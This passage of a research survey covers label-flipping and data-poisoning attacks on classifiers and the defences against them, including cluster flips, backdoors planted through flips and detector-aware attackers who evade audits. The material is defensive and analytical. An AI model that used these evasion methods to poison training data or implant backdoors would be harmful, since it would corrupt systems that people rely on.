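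All four defences depend on a model trained on the poisoned data. The study did not test the silhouette on given labels or neighbourhood disagreement on features from a frozen encoder. An audit before training also can't detect labels that are changed later. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), malicious code in the training system rewrites a cluster's labels in memory during the last passes through the data but leaves the stored labels correct.

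### The impossibility result

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners can't resist this kind of attack. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The data consist of k groups that don't overlap, and the learner knows which group each example belongs to.
- The learner gives every example in a group the same label, chosen from two classes.
- It chooses this label using only the training labels in that group, and picks the one with the fewest disagreements.

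If n training examples are divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k members. The attacker adds a copy of each member with the opposite label. The group then contains equal numbers of each label, and nothing in the data shows which half is original. Adding one more false example gives the attacker's label a majority in the group.

With 1,000 examples in five groups, this takes about 200 false examples at most. It can take far fewer if the groups are unequal. For example, if the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 false examples are enough over 99% of the time.

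In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) proved a version for label flips that applies to any group, not just the smallest. Flipping labels also takes fewer changes than adding examples. In a group of 101 correctly labelled examples, 51 flips create a false majority, while an attacker who can only add examples needs 102.

The third assumption is the most restrictive. The model comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which treats each class as a mixture of many groups, most of them rare. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fit it well, but neural networks fit it only partly. Even at strength 2, no group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy.

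An audit that compares a group with other groups doesn't meet the assumption either. If the buses lie nearer to the cars than to the buildings, their position is evidence about their label, and a vote among buses would miss it. The silhouette uses this evidence, but the evidence supports the false label in the example with points 12 and 13.

The theorem also doesn't cover defences that use human help. Jagielski and colleagues suggest getting around it with a carefully labelled validation set, but the defender has to know which groups to include.

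### Flipping just over half of a cluster

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that tries to change the labels of clusters with as few flips as possible. The attack fits a set of centres to the data, each with a class label, and every example gets the label of its nearest centre. To change a centre's label, the attacker needs to flip half the labels in its cluster plus one. The attack starts with the clusters that need the fewest flips, which are usually the smallest, and continues until it reaches the limit on flips.

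Suppose three clusters have 11, 21 and 101 members, all correctly labelled, and the attacker has a budget of 20 label flips. Changing the clusters' labels takes 6, 11 and 51 flips respectively. The attacker has enough flips to change the first two, which takes 17 flips and makes the classifier wrong on 32 examples. Tavallali and colleagues prove that, if the cluster centres stay fixed, the number of extra errors is at most twice the budget.

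But half-flipped clusters are easier to notice. If the flips are placed at random, every example's label disagrees with those of about half its neighbours. This shows that something is wrong with the cluster, though not which labels are false. To avoid this disagreement, the attacker has to flip the whole cluster, which takes 32 flips for the same 32 errors. An attacker with a small budget therefore has a reason to flip only half of a cluster, but an audit based on neighbours is a reason to flip all of it.

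Tavallali and colleagues compared their cluster attack with flipping labels at random and with flipping the labels of examples that a classifier was unsure about. They used handwritten digits, clothing images and satellite data, and tested decision trees, support vector machines and several other models, but not neural networks. The cluster attack raised the test error at least as much as the alternatives. In some tests, the attacker fitted the cluster centres to 80% of the data while the victim trained on 20%. The researchers report that the attack also worked without this advantage.

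Their defence gives each centre a radius and ignores examples outside it. It then removes whole clusters if doing so lowers the error on a clean validation set 8% the size of the training set. It found up to 70% of the flipped labels, and about half of the examples it removed had false labels. Like the suggestion by Jagielski and colleagues, it depends on labels that the attacker couldn't change.

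### Which groups and models are most at risk

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found no strong link between a group's size and its vulnerability, whereas Tavallali and colleagues expect small groups to be the easiest targets. Rose and colleagues attacked linear support vector machines by adding examples chosen with a stronger method than label flipping. For each group, they counted how many added examples it took to make the classifier mislabel half of the group. They tested more than 12,000 groups in artificial data and 2,736 in UCI Adult.

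When the classes overlapped, almost every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, attacking the most resistant of the illustrated groups required adding examples equal to 3.5% of the training set. In a dataset with well-separated classes, attacks required adding about 5% to 36%.

The best predictor of an attack's difficulty was how much worse a classifier must do on other data to get the group wrong. To measure this, Rose and colleagues considered classifiers that misclassify at least half of the group, found the one with the lowest loss on the clean data, and compared that loss with the normal classifier's. Attacks were easy when the difference was small. A group at the outer edge of the data can be easy to separate from the rest, while a group surrounded by its own class is hard to misclassify without also getting its neighbours wrong.

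A group's description is a much poorer guide to how many examples an attack must add. Two groups of women in clerical jobs in UCI Adult differed only in relationship status, and the normal classifier labelled everyone in both groups correctly. Attacking the group recorded as "Not In Family" required adding examples equal to 7% of the training set, compared with 2% for the group recorded as "Unmarried".

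A large network can bend its decision boundary around a single group, which a linear classifier can't do. Gupta and colleagues flipped labels in 1,626 experiments on UCI Adult, internet comments and celebrity photographs. When they flipped two thirds of a group's labels, the damage was greater for the largest models than for the smallest, by 89% on UCI Adult, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs.

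Model size affected accuracy loss most in medium-sized groups. For example, on a group of 314 non-toxic comments related to Buddhism, the smallest language model lost 2 percentage points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. In the largest groups, losses were similar across all models. In the smallest, the average loss was only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that small clusters are the best targets. Gupta and colleagues flipped a fixed share of each group, so small groups received few flips, whereas Tavallali and colleagues measured the damage done by a fixed budget. The groups also differ in kind, because clusters are compact by construction, while people who share recorded traits may be scattered across the feature space, leaving the model no single region in which to learn the false label.

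### The cost to honest minorities

In the ten-point example, an audit that deletes every point with a negative silhouette causes the same errors as the attack, even without an attacker. It deletes the correctly labelled points at 12 and 13. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the remaining points then assigns new examples at 12 and 13 to B, because 18 is closer to them than 3.

Uncalibrated detectors do similar harm through their bias against small classes. When Chibane and colleagues ran one on a set of text messages, about 90% of which were legitimate, the five messages it ranked as most suspicious were all labelled spam, but three of those labels were correct.

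Defences that rely on low loss have similar side effects. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021), keeping only low-loss examples after a label-flipping attack raised overall accuracy but made the classifier less fair between groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) studied training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. For the majority group, confidence continued to match accuracy until more than about a quarter of labels were wrong, but for a minority that made up 30% of the data, the match worsened even when few labels were wrong.

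One remedy is to compare rare examples with more suitable references. *Addressing Long-Tail Noisy Label Learning Problems* (2024) describes a method that uses distances to class centres, because selecting examples by low loss fails when some classes are rare. This method can help with a rare class, but not with a rare cluster far from the centre of a common class.

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) instead trains a separate classifier for each known group and sets separate cut-offs, so the majority group's data doesn't determine what counts as normal for every group. But this could make a cluster attack more effective. If an attacker has flipped most of a group's labels, a classifier trained only on that group will learn the false ones, as in the impossibility result.

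No score can settle the hardest cases, which are single examples from rare groups. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* points out that a wrong label in a well-populated group can be inferred from the group's other labels, but these examples have no others to compare with. *LEMoN* (2024) warns that its neighbour-based detector may flag rare concepts, under-represented languages and images of minority groups. It advises using the detector to choose examples for expert review, not to delete data automatically.

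Reviewing only the flagged examples would miss a completely flipped cluster, so a defender should also check clusters that seem normal. With ten classes, the defender could divide each into ten clusters using features from a frozen encoder and check five random examples from each cluster. At ten seconds per image, this takes less than an hour and a half. One correct check exposes a cluster in which every label is false. If half the labels are false, the chance that all five examples look right is about 3%. The defender could still miss a flipped group that is much smaller than the cluster containing it.

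## Correcting labels after an attack

A defender who suspects an attack can try to restore the true labels, or at least remove the false ones, before training. The methods differ mainly in how many trusted labels they need, meaning labels that the attacker could not have changed. A repair that uses trusted labels is worthwhile only if it leads to a better classifier than training on the trusted examples alone.

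### Relabelling by a vote of the neighbours

The simplest repair, described in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018), can run without trusted labels. It gives each training example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours if the share of neighbours with that label is at least a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1. The defender can repeat this until no labels change.

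With two classes and η at 0.5, the condition always holds, because one label has at least half the votes. The method then ignores the example's own label and copies the majority. A higher threshold changes fewer labels. Suppose an attacker flips 20% of the labels at random and k is 10. For an example well inside its class, at least six neighbours have the right label 97% of the time, so a simple majority corrects nearly every flip. With η at 0.8, at least eight neighbours must have the right label, which happens only 68% of the time, so about a third of the flips remain. But the higher threshold almost never changes a correct label to a wrong one, while the simple majority does so about 0.6% of the time, not counting ties.

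Paudice and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier with 100 training examples. Their attack flipped each remaining label in turn, retrained the classifier each time, and kept the flip that raised the loss most. Choosing 20 flips takes 1,810 training runs. The flips multiplied the classifier's error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens. After relabelling with η at 0.5, the error was close to its level before the attack on the cancer and spam data and slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

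On the cancer data, larger values of k worked better when many labels were false, and smaller values when few were. We would expect this from voting. With 20% random flips, three neighbours outvote a correct label about 10% of the time, and eleven neighbours about 1% of the time. But in a small training set, a large k also includes neighbours from the other side of the class border.

Paudice and colleagues chose k using a separate set of 100 clean examples, so their experiments did rely on trusted labels. That set was as large as the training set, so a classifier trained on it alone should have been as accurate, on average, as one trained without an attack. The results therefore show that relabelling can undo this attack, but not that it would have helped a defender who already had those clean examples. A defender without clean examples would have to guess k and would probably do a little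 worse.

Relabelling also makes some correct labels wrong where the classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expect this to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm to the classifier. An equal effect is less likely if one class is much larger, because most neighbours near the border then belong to that class and decide the vote. Paudice and colleagues left to future work attacks that flip the labels of neighbouring points, such as whole clusters, so that the wrong labels reinforce each other.

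### Curie

Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, remove suspicious examples instead of relabelling them, and use a whole cluster as the neighbourhood. They designed the method for support vector machines that a company retrains regularly on new data. It has four steps:

1. Reduce the number of features and cluster the examples with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions into clusters of any shape. This step ignores the labels.
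2. Add the label to each example as an extra feature, with 0 for one class and a weight ω for the other.
3. Compute each example's mean squared distance to other members of its cluster, using the extra feature as well.
4. Remove every example whose distance is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average.

A difference in label adds ω² to the squared distance between two examples. An example's score is therefore v + ω²d, where v is its mean squared distance in the original features and d is the share of its cluster with a different label. In a cluster of 100 examples with five flipped labels, d is about 0.96 for a flipped example and 0.05 for the others. When the weight ω is large, Curie is close to computing neighbourhood disagreement over the cluster.

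The cut-off in standard deviations limits how many flips Curie can handle. If the label term dominates and a share q of every cluster is flipped, the flipped examples lie √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations above the average. This distance is 4.4 for 5% flips and 1.5 for 30%, so Curie would remove nothing once the share exceeded about 27%. Small classes are at risk by the same formula. If DBSCAN puts all the data in one cluster and one class makes up 20% of it, every correctly labelled member of that class lies 2 standard deviations above the average, and Curie deletes the class.

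Laishram and Phoha tested the method on 2,500 images of handwritten zeros and ones, plus up to 125 poisoned examples. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the classifier assigned to the positive class.

| Poison added | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, Curie | False positives, no defence | False positives, Curie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
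| 1% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 93.4% | 99.1% | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 85.1% | 99.0% | 22.1% | 1.9% |

Zeros and ones are among the easiest digits to tell apart, which suits Curie because it relies on clusters matching classes. With twos added as a third class and 125 poisoned examples, accuracy was 91.8% without Curie and 96.1% with it, compared with 97.8% on clean data. The attack altered the images as well as giving them false labels, so the test doesn't measure how well Curie finds unaltered images with flipped labels.

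Part of the improvement in the table may come from how Laishram and Phoha measured accuracy. They used cross-validation but don't say whether they kept the poisoned examples out of the test folds. If the test folds included poisoned examples when they tested without a defence, even a perfect classifier would have scored only about 95% at the highest level of poisoning.

They conclude that Curie is not very sensitive to the weight ω. With 2% poison, accuracy was at least 99.0% for every weight they tried from 100 to 5,000. But it fell to 94.8% with a weight of 1 and 91.7% with a weight of 10,000, both below the 95.7% without a defence. The useful range depends on the scale of the features. These pixels ran from 0 to 255, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would shift the range to roughly 0.4 to 20.

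### Outlier detectors trained on trusted examples

With some trusted examples, a defender can learn what each class normally looks like. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) trains a separate outlier detector on the trusted examples of each class. One version draws 20 trusted examples and measures the distance from a new example to the nearest of them. The defender removes the new example if this distance is greater than the distance for 99% of the trusted examples in its labelled class.

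On a spam dataset, the classifier had an 11.2% error without an attack. Adding 20% of specially designed poison raised this to 19.5%, and the detector reduced it to 11.6%. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raised the error to 18.0%, but the detector reduced it only to 14.9%. Flipped labels were harder to detect because they belonged to real emails, while the designed poison lay far from any real email. A detector that keeps 99% of genuine spam also keeps many ordinary emails labelled as spam, because the two classes share much of their vocabulary.

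The researchers used 200 trusted emails for the detector and 200 suspect ones for the classifier. Training the classifier on the trusted emails alone should have given an error of about 11%, which is lower than the error after repairing flipped labels.

They also tested a method that leaves the labels alone and corrects the training loss. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the corrected loss is

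(0.8 × loss on the given label − 0.2 × loss on the opposite label) / 0.6

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. The method needs the flip rates, which Paudice and colleagues estimated by cross-validation on the suspect data. When labels in the spam data were flipped at random, the resulting classifier was on average worse than one trained with no defence, even though the formula assumes random flips. With only 200 emails, the loss for any one training set may be far from the average.

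### Two defences for Android malware

Taheri and colleagues propose two ways to repair labels after their silhouette-based attack. Both rely on a validation set that has trusted labels and is a third the size of the training set.

The voting defence decides each training app's label by four votes. The first comes from label propagation, which links similar apps in a network and passes the trusted labels along the links. The second comes from label spreading, which works similarly but lets the starting labels change, making it more tolerant of errors. The third comes from a neural network trained on the validation set, and the fourth is the app's suspect label. The first three votes derive from trusted labels, and if they agree, they outvote the suspect label. If they split two to one, the suspect label can at most create a tie, and the paper gives no rule for ties.

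The index defence also trains a neural network on the validation set and uses it to predict a label for every training app. It then checks each app with four measures that compare two groupings of the same items:

- The **Rand index** is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, because both put the two items together or both keep them apart.
- **Mutual information** measures how much one grouping reveals about the other.
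- **Homogeneity** is 1 if each predicted group contains only one true class, and lower if the groups are mixed.
- The **Fowlkes–Mallows index** takes the pairs that each grouping puts together, finds the share that the other grouping also puts together, and combines the two shares in a geometric mean.

The defence computes all four measures on the validation set, adds one training app and computes them again. If the changes add up to between −0.1 and 0.1, it accepts the app with its predicted label.

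Taheri and colleagues compared their defences with the neighbour relabelling method. The table shows the share of malware that the retrained network missed when it used all the features.

| Dataset and features | No defence | Neighbour relabelling | Voting | Indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, permissions | 10.71% | 4.95% | 2.17% | 1.44% |
| Drebin, API calls | 16.59% | 10.78% | 6.62% | 2.53% |
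| Drebin, intents | 49.21% | 39.10% | 10.20% | 2.00% |
| Contagio, permissions | 6.67% | 3.53% | 1.65% | 0.94% |
| Contagio, API calls | 29.70% | 19.81% | 6.59% | 1.47% |
| Contagio, intents | 45.83% | 35.11% | 6.28% | 1.75% |
| Genome, permissions | 5.95% | 5.60% | 1.29% | 1.33% |
| Genome, API calls | 32.29% | 19.91% | 7.40% | 0.84% |
| Genome, intents | 45.22% | 41.79% | 7.27% | 1.10% |

Both defences did far better than neighbour relabelling, which works poorly here because the attack flips the labels of whole regions. But the comparison is uneven, since neighbour relabelling learns only from the suspect labels.

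The results with 300 selected features are less informative. For Drebin intents, the miss rates were 0.43% with voting, 0.54% with the indices and 6.91% with neighbour relabelling. These low rates probably come from a network that classifies almost everything as malware, as in the attack results for the same features.

### What the four indices contribute

The index test can hardly ever reject an app. A validation set of m apps has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and one more app adds m pairs. Even if the groupings agreed on every old pair and disagreed on every new one, the Rand index would fall by only

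m / (m(m + 1)/2) = 2/(m + 1)

With 1,000 apps, that is 0.002, and the other three indices also change little. If the validation set has 500 apps of each class and the two groupings match perfectly, adding one app on which they disagree changes the four indices by about 0.02 in total, a fifth of what the test allows. A single such app could fail the test only if the validation set had fewer than about 170 apps. By comparison, a fifth of the full Drebin collection is about 23,700 apps.

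If the test accepts nearly every app, the defence replaces the training labels with the predictions of a network trained on trusted data. The suspect labels are then unused, so the strength of the attack shouldn't matter. The results fit this explanation. The miss rate ranged from 6% to 49% without a defence, but stayed between 0.8% and 2.5% with the index defence.

This is an inference from the published algorithm that Taheri and colleagues didn't test. They could have checked it by removing the index test, or by using the network trained on the validation set directly as the malware detector. If that network misses about as much malware as the repaired one, the repair adds nothing.

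### Reweighting with TrAdaBoost

A defender can also train on the trusted and suspect labels together and adjust their weights during training. *A Label Flipping Attack on Machine Learning Model and Its Defense Mechanism* does this with TrAdaBoost, an algorithm for combining a small set of relevant examples with a larger set of less reliable ones. TrAdaBoost trains a series of classifiers. After each round, it reweights the examples that the classifier got wrong, raising the weight of the relevant ones and lowering the weight of the less reliable ones.

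In the standard version, with n less reliable examples and N rounds, each mistake on one of them multiplies its weight by

1 / (1 + √(2 ln n / N))

With 1,000 suspect labels and 20 rounds, this factor is about 0.55. A label that disagrees with the classifier in five rounds keeps about 5% of its original weight, before any rescaling. The defence uses these weights to decide which labels are false, changes those labels, and retrains the classifier. The paper reports better protection than earlier methods.

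Unlike the index defence, this approach still learns from the suspect labels, so it could do better than training on the trusted examples alone. But a correctly labelled example from an unusual group may also get less weight if the trusted set contains nothing like it. With two classes, "correcting" that example would then switch its label to the wrong class.

### Checking a whole dataset for an attack

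Every repair can damage clean data, so it helps to know whether an attack has taken place. Data-complexity measures describe how hard a dataset is to classify. One of them is the share of points that the minimum spanning tree links to a point of another class. In the nine-point example from the silhouette section, this share rises from 2/9 to 4/9 when the annotator mislabels point 3.

A defender can compute several such measures for many datasets, some clean and some attacked, and train a classifier to distinguish them. If the classifier detects an attack on a new dataset, the defender uses a training method that tolerates false labels. Otherwise the defender trains normally and avoids an unnecessary repair. The defender can also find individual flipped labels by removing an example and its nearest neighbours and measuring how much the complexity changes.

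These measures can miss an attack on a whole cluster, because the attack can move the border between classes without making it more complicated. In the ten-point example where the attacker relabels the pair at 12 and 13, the share of points with a link to another class is 2/10 both before and after the attack.

*Poison is Not Traceless* (2023) uses complexity measures to estimate how much damage an attack has done. Its detector, Diva, learns from other datasets how accurate a model should be on clean data with a given complexity. It needs no trusted labels from the suspect dataset. But it assumes that every attacker wants to reduce the model's performance as much as possible, which isn't the case for backdoors and attacks on small groups.

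### Data that stay with their owners

A server in federated learning never sees the labels, but it can cluster the model updates clients send. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) show in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* that it matters which part of an update the server uses.

Training adjusts a network using the error p − y for each class, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". If an honest client labels the photograph "dog", the errors are −0.3 for "dog" and +0.2 for "cat". If an attacker labels it "cat", the errors are +0.7 and −0.8. The two clients push the network's outputs for these classes in opposite directions.

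This conflict barely shows in a complete update. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, once honestly and once after flipping the labels of one class. The angle between the two complete updates was 0.41 degrees, but it was 115 degrees for the parameters attached to the outputs of the two affected classes.

Their defence finds the two outputs with the largest gradients and uses k-means to split the clients into two clusters by those gradients. It then excludes the cluster that is smaller or more tightly packed, since attackers with the same goal send similar updates. They tested it with up to half the clients attacking. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which clients had different mixes of classes, when 40% of clients were attackers, the accuracy on dogs varied during training by 15% of its mean with the defence and 28% with plain averaging.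 Without an attack, both figures were 14%.

The defence always excludes one of the two clusters, so it discards honest updates when nobody is attacking. That did little harm in these tests, but it could repeatedly exclude a small group of clients with unusual data.

*Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils* (Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, 2026) corrects the labels on the clients' devices. Its method, Fed-RoSeC, clusters 100 clients into ten groups by the distance between their updates, and sorts the groups into honest, noisy and malicious. It then trains a model with only the honest clients. Each remaining client applies this model to its own apps and relabels those with the highest losses. Clients whose labels improve enough rejoin the training, and the others eventually use the model's predictions as labels for all their apps.

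The researchers trained on Android apps released before 2016 and tested on later ones. In three scenarios, where 20%, 55% and 76% of labels were wrong, Fed-RoSeC reduced the share of wrong labels to below 10%. FedCorr, another correction method, made the labels worse in the two harder scenarios because it followed the majority of labels, which were wrong. When few labels were wrong, the two methods produced about equally good malware detectors.

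The reduction from 76% wrong labels to below 10% depends on the attackers' cooperation. In that scenario, 70% of clients are malicious and flip all their labels, so getting below 10% requires correcting at least six sevenths of those labels. Real attackers could refuse to run the correction. The server could still exclude them, but it would then have much less data.

Fed-RoSeC must also identify which group is honest without trusted labels. If attackers flip every label, their data look like honest data with the names "malware" and "harmless" swapped, so a majority vote fails when most clients are malicious. Augello and colleagues instead assume that honest updates vary more, and use the shape of the distribution of distances to decide which group is honest. When they replaced this rule with a fixed choice that was right in about 71% of experiments, performance fell sharply at high noise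 levels. A few apps with trusted labels could identify the honest group more directly. For example, if a model trained by the honest group is right 90% of the time and one trained by the attackers is right 10% of the time, the first would classify about 18 of 20 trusted apps correctly and the second about 2.

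## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

In most of the tests so far, the attacker chose label flips without considering the audit. But an attacker could plan for the audit, because the best encoders are public, only a few scores are in common use, and anyone with the images can compute them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, warn that testing a defence only against basic attacks can give a false sense of security. Such tests are still common. Dey and Islam report that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, identify the lack of adaptive attackers as a weakness in how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that attackers can weaken several detectors of individual backdoored inputs by adapting to them.

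### A detector-aware attacker on CIFAR-10

Dey and Islam gave an attacker the defender's encoder, score and cut-off, and both sides ran the same scoring code. This detector-aware attacker still prefers label flips that strengthen the backdoor, but makes only those that the audit would score as ordinary.

In the dog-to-cat attack, the centroid margin, which had done best against the unaware attacker, found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while neighbourhood disagreement found 58.5% of them. This comparison is biased towards neighbourhood disagreement, because the attacker chose the flips to evade the centroid margin. But when the attacker targeted each score in turn, with the same limit on how suspicious a flip could look, 579 flips stayed below the limit for the centroid margin and only 5 for neighbourhood disagreement.

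Dey and Islam attribute the difference to the coarseness of neighbourhood disagreement, which left many of the most suspicious images tied but is an advantage here. Any dog surrounded by 20 other dogs scores 1 when labelled "cat", so the attacker can't pick one that looks slightly less suspicious. The score drops only in steps of 0.05, one for each cat that replaces a dog among the neighbours. The centroid margin varies continuously, so the attacker can usually find some flips that score just below any cut-off.

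Coarseness is probably not the whole explanation, because the two scores also measure different things. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.50 to the dogs' centre and 0.48 to the cats' centre. If it is labelled "cat", its centroid margin is only 0.02, but 18 of its 20 neighbours may be dogs, a neighbourhood disagreement of 90%. Testing a finer score that also uses neighbours would show how much coarseness matters by itself, but Dey and Islam report this test only for the two scores above.

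### What hiding costs the attacker

Dey and Islam also retrained the classifier after each audit deleted 5% of the data. The table shows how often the dog-to-cat backdoor still worked. The first row comes from the earlier tests with an attacker unaware of the detector, where each audit deleted 2,728 images instead of 2,500.

| Attacker | After the neighbourhood audit | After the centroid audit |
|---|---|---|
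| Unaware of the audit | 53.6% | 24.3% |
| Hides from neighbourhood disagreement | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Hides from the centroid margin | 22.2% | 24.2% |

Switching to the score the attacker was not hiding from did not help the defender. Switching to the centroid margin made the result 2 percentage points worse when the attacker was hiding from neighbourhood disagreement. If the attacker was hiding from the centroid margin, switching to neighbourhood disagreement improved the result by 2 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

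Deletion lowered the success of these hidden attacks by only 4 to 5 points. Even with no audit, the backdoor from the hidden flips would have worked roughly 19% or 28% of the time, depending on the score the attacker was avoiding, compared with 94.7% for the unaware attacker's backdoor. Most of the protection came from limiting the attacker to inconspicuous flips, which are poor at planting a backdoor.

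However, an attacker who knows the audit can also choose not to hide from it. Ignoring the neighbourhood audit worked far better for the attacker (53.6%) than hiding from it (13.8%). A defender who judges each audit by its worst result in the table would therefore still choose the centroid audit for this attack, even though its score is much easier to evade. Dey and Islam emphasise that the best audit against an unaware attacker is the first to fail against an informed one, which is true of the share of flips found but not of the results for the retrained model.

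A stronger attacker could do better than any of these. The attacker tested here chooses which images to flip, but has to accept the new label that the original attack assigned to each. It also doesn't rerun the search for useful labels to also look for labels that avoid detection. Dey and Islam therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well the audits protect a model.

### When finding more flips stops helping

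Against an attacker trying to evade the centroid margin, the neighbourhood audit found 45.0% of the flips and the centroid audit found 28.4%. Yet attack success on the retrained models differed by only 2 points. Dey and Islam conclude that removal saturates, meaning that beyond some point, finding more flips no longer makes the model safer.

One possible reason is that the original attack uses more flips than it needs. It works almost as well with 1,000 flips as with 1,500, so an audit can remove many flips without weakening the attack much. The two audits also delete different images, and the extra flips that one of them finds may contribute little to the backdoor.

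The evidence for saturation is weak because it comes from one comparison with three training runs per audit. Removing more flips must also help eventually, since deleting all of them would reduce attack success to about the ordinary error of 6.1%. Still, the result suggests that raising recall from 28% to 45% may help little, and that a defender should also consider training methods that are less sensitive to wrong labels.

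### Counting the flips that could pass unnoticed

Before any attack, a defender with correct labels can estimate how many images an attacker could mislabel without being detected. For the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam compute the neighbourhood disagreement each dog photograph would have if it were labelled "cat". They count the photographs that would score 0.5 or less, meaning that at least 10 of their 20 nearest neighbours are cats. With the features already saved, this takes seconds for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and needs no training.

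The next table compares this count with the results for the unaware attacker. The audit is the centroid margin with trimmed centres.

| Attack | Possible unnoticed flips | AUPRC | Attack success, no audit | Attack success after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

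The count separated the one attack that the audit removed from the three that it only weakened. It also ranked the four attacks correctly by AUPRC, although a random ranking would be right one time in 24 and two of the values are almost equal. It did not predict how much of a backdoor would survive the audit. The count for dogs and cats was 3.7 times the count for cars and trucks, but attack success after the audit was the same.

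The zero-count result rests on one pair, truck to deer, because Dey and Islam trained classifiers for only that one of the 29 pairs (out of 90) with a count of zero. They also tested an attacker who tries to hide by limiting the neighbourhood score of each flip. With no limit, the backdoor worked 99.9% of the time. This fell to 1.7% when each flip had to score 0.9 or less, and to 0.2% when the limit was 0.5. Only 8 trucks could be relabelled as deer within the 0.9 limit, compared with 1,164 dogs relabelled as cats.

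The cut-off can also change which direction looks more vulnerable. At 0.5, dogs that could pass as cats outnumber cats that could pass as dogs by more than three to one. At 0.9, slightly more cats could pass as dogs (1,223) than dogs could pass as cats (1,164).

The audit can miss flips even when the count is zero. In the truck-to-deer attack, the neighbourhood audit missed about 130 of the 1,500 flips at the same cut-off of 0.5. Some flips involved other classes, which this count leaves out. Flips that lie close together also lower each other's scores, as in attacks on whole clusters. The count is based on one flip at a time among correct labels, so it is a lower bound on how many flips an attacker can hide.

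The count needs correct labels, so a defender can't use it to screen a suspect dataset. They could compute it on a trusted dataset with similar classes to decide which pairs of classes need human review. Dey and Islam did not test whether a count based on the suspect labels would still separate the zero cases from the others.

### The same count for the silhouette

A defender can make a similar count for the silhouette on given labels. Let d be an image's mean distance to the class b that an attacker might label it as, and m its smallest mean distance to any other class, including its true one. After the flip, its score would be

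(m − d) / max(m, d)

The count for a pair of classes is the number of images in the first class whose silhouette would stay above the audit's cut-off if they were labelled as the second. Counting them takes almost no extra computation, because calculating the silhouette already requires the mean distances from each image to each class.

This is even simpler with two classes, because a flip only reverses the sign of the score. If the audit flags scores below −0.2, it misses a single flip when the point scores 0.2 or less with its correct label. Among the nine points on a line, only point 5 meets this condition, with a score of 0, so the count is 1 for flips from A to B and 0 for flips from B to A.

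In the earlier example of two large classes, about 4% or 21% of each class would pass this test, depending on the distance between the centres. With 5,000 points per class, that is about 200 or 1,050 possible flips in each.

There seems to be no published count of this kind for the silhouette, or any test of whether it predicts the result of an attack. The silhouette varies continuously and is computed from whole classes, so against an attacker who knows the detector it would probably behave more like the centroid margin than like neighbourhood disagreement.

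### Attacks with designed or altered inputs

An attacker who can also supply inputs has far more freedom. Koh and colleagues studied attackers who add new examples instead of flipping existing labels. They tested five filters, which discard examples that are

- far from the centre of their class,
- far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres,
- far from their nearest neighbours,
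- poorly fitted by a model trained on all the data, or
- outside the main directions in which the data vary.

None of the existing attacks tested got past these filters. But attacks designed with the filters in mind did, by adding poisoned examples equal to only 3% of the training data. They raised the error of a linear support vector machine (SVM) from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews. They succeeded partly because a filter based on distances to neighbours classes poisoned examples as normal when they are close together.

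These results show that a filter can work against every existing attack and still fail against one designed to pass it. It's unclear from these results whether label flips could do the same damage. The attacker designed the inputs and knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, whereas someone who can only flip labels has to use the inputs already there. The neighbour filter also ignored labels, whereas neighbourhood disagreement uses them.

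Altered inputs can also change the clusters an algorithm finds. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018), first published in 2013, set out a framework for such attacks based on the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to change the data. In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) altered a single input while keeping it from looking like an outlier. In a set of handwritten ones and fours, this put 24 of 363 images in the wrong cluster, nearly all of them unaltered.

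That test used Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering in which one changed merge can move a whole group of points. K-means was less affected on the other datasets, where only 2 wheat grains and 5 hand postures changed clusters, counting the altered example in each case.

The attacker doesn't need to know the clustering algorithm. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, found changes that damaged the clustering by repeatedly submitting altered data and looking at the resulting clusters. The altered inputs also misled ordinary classifiers, including SVMs and neural networks.

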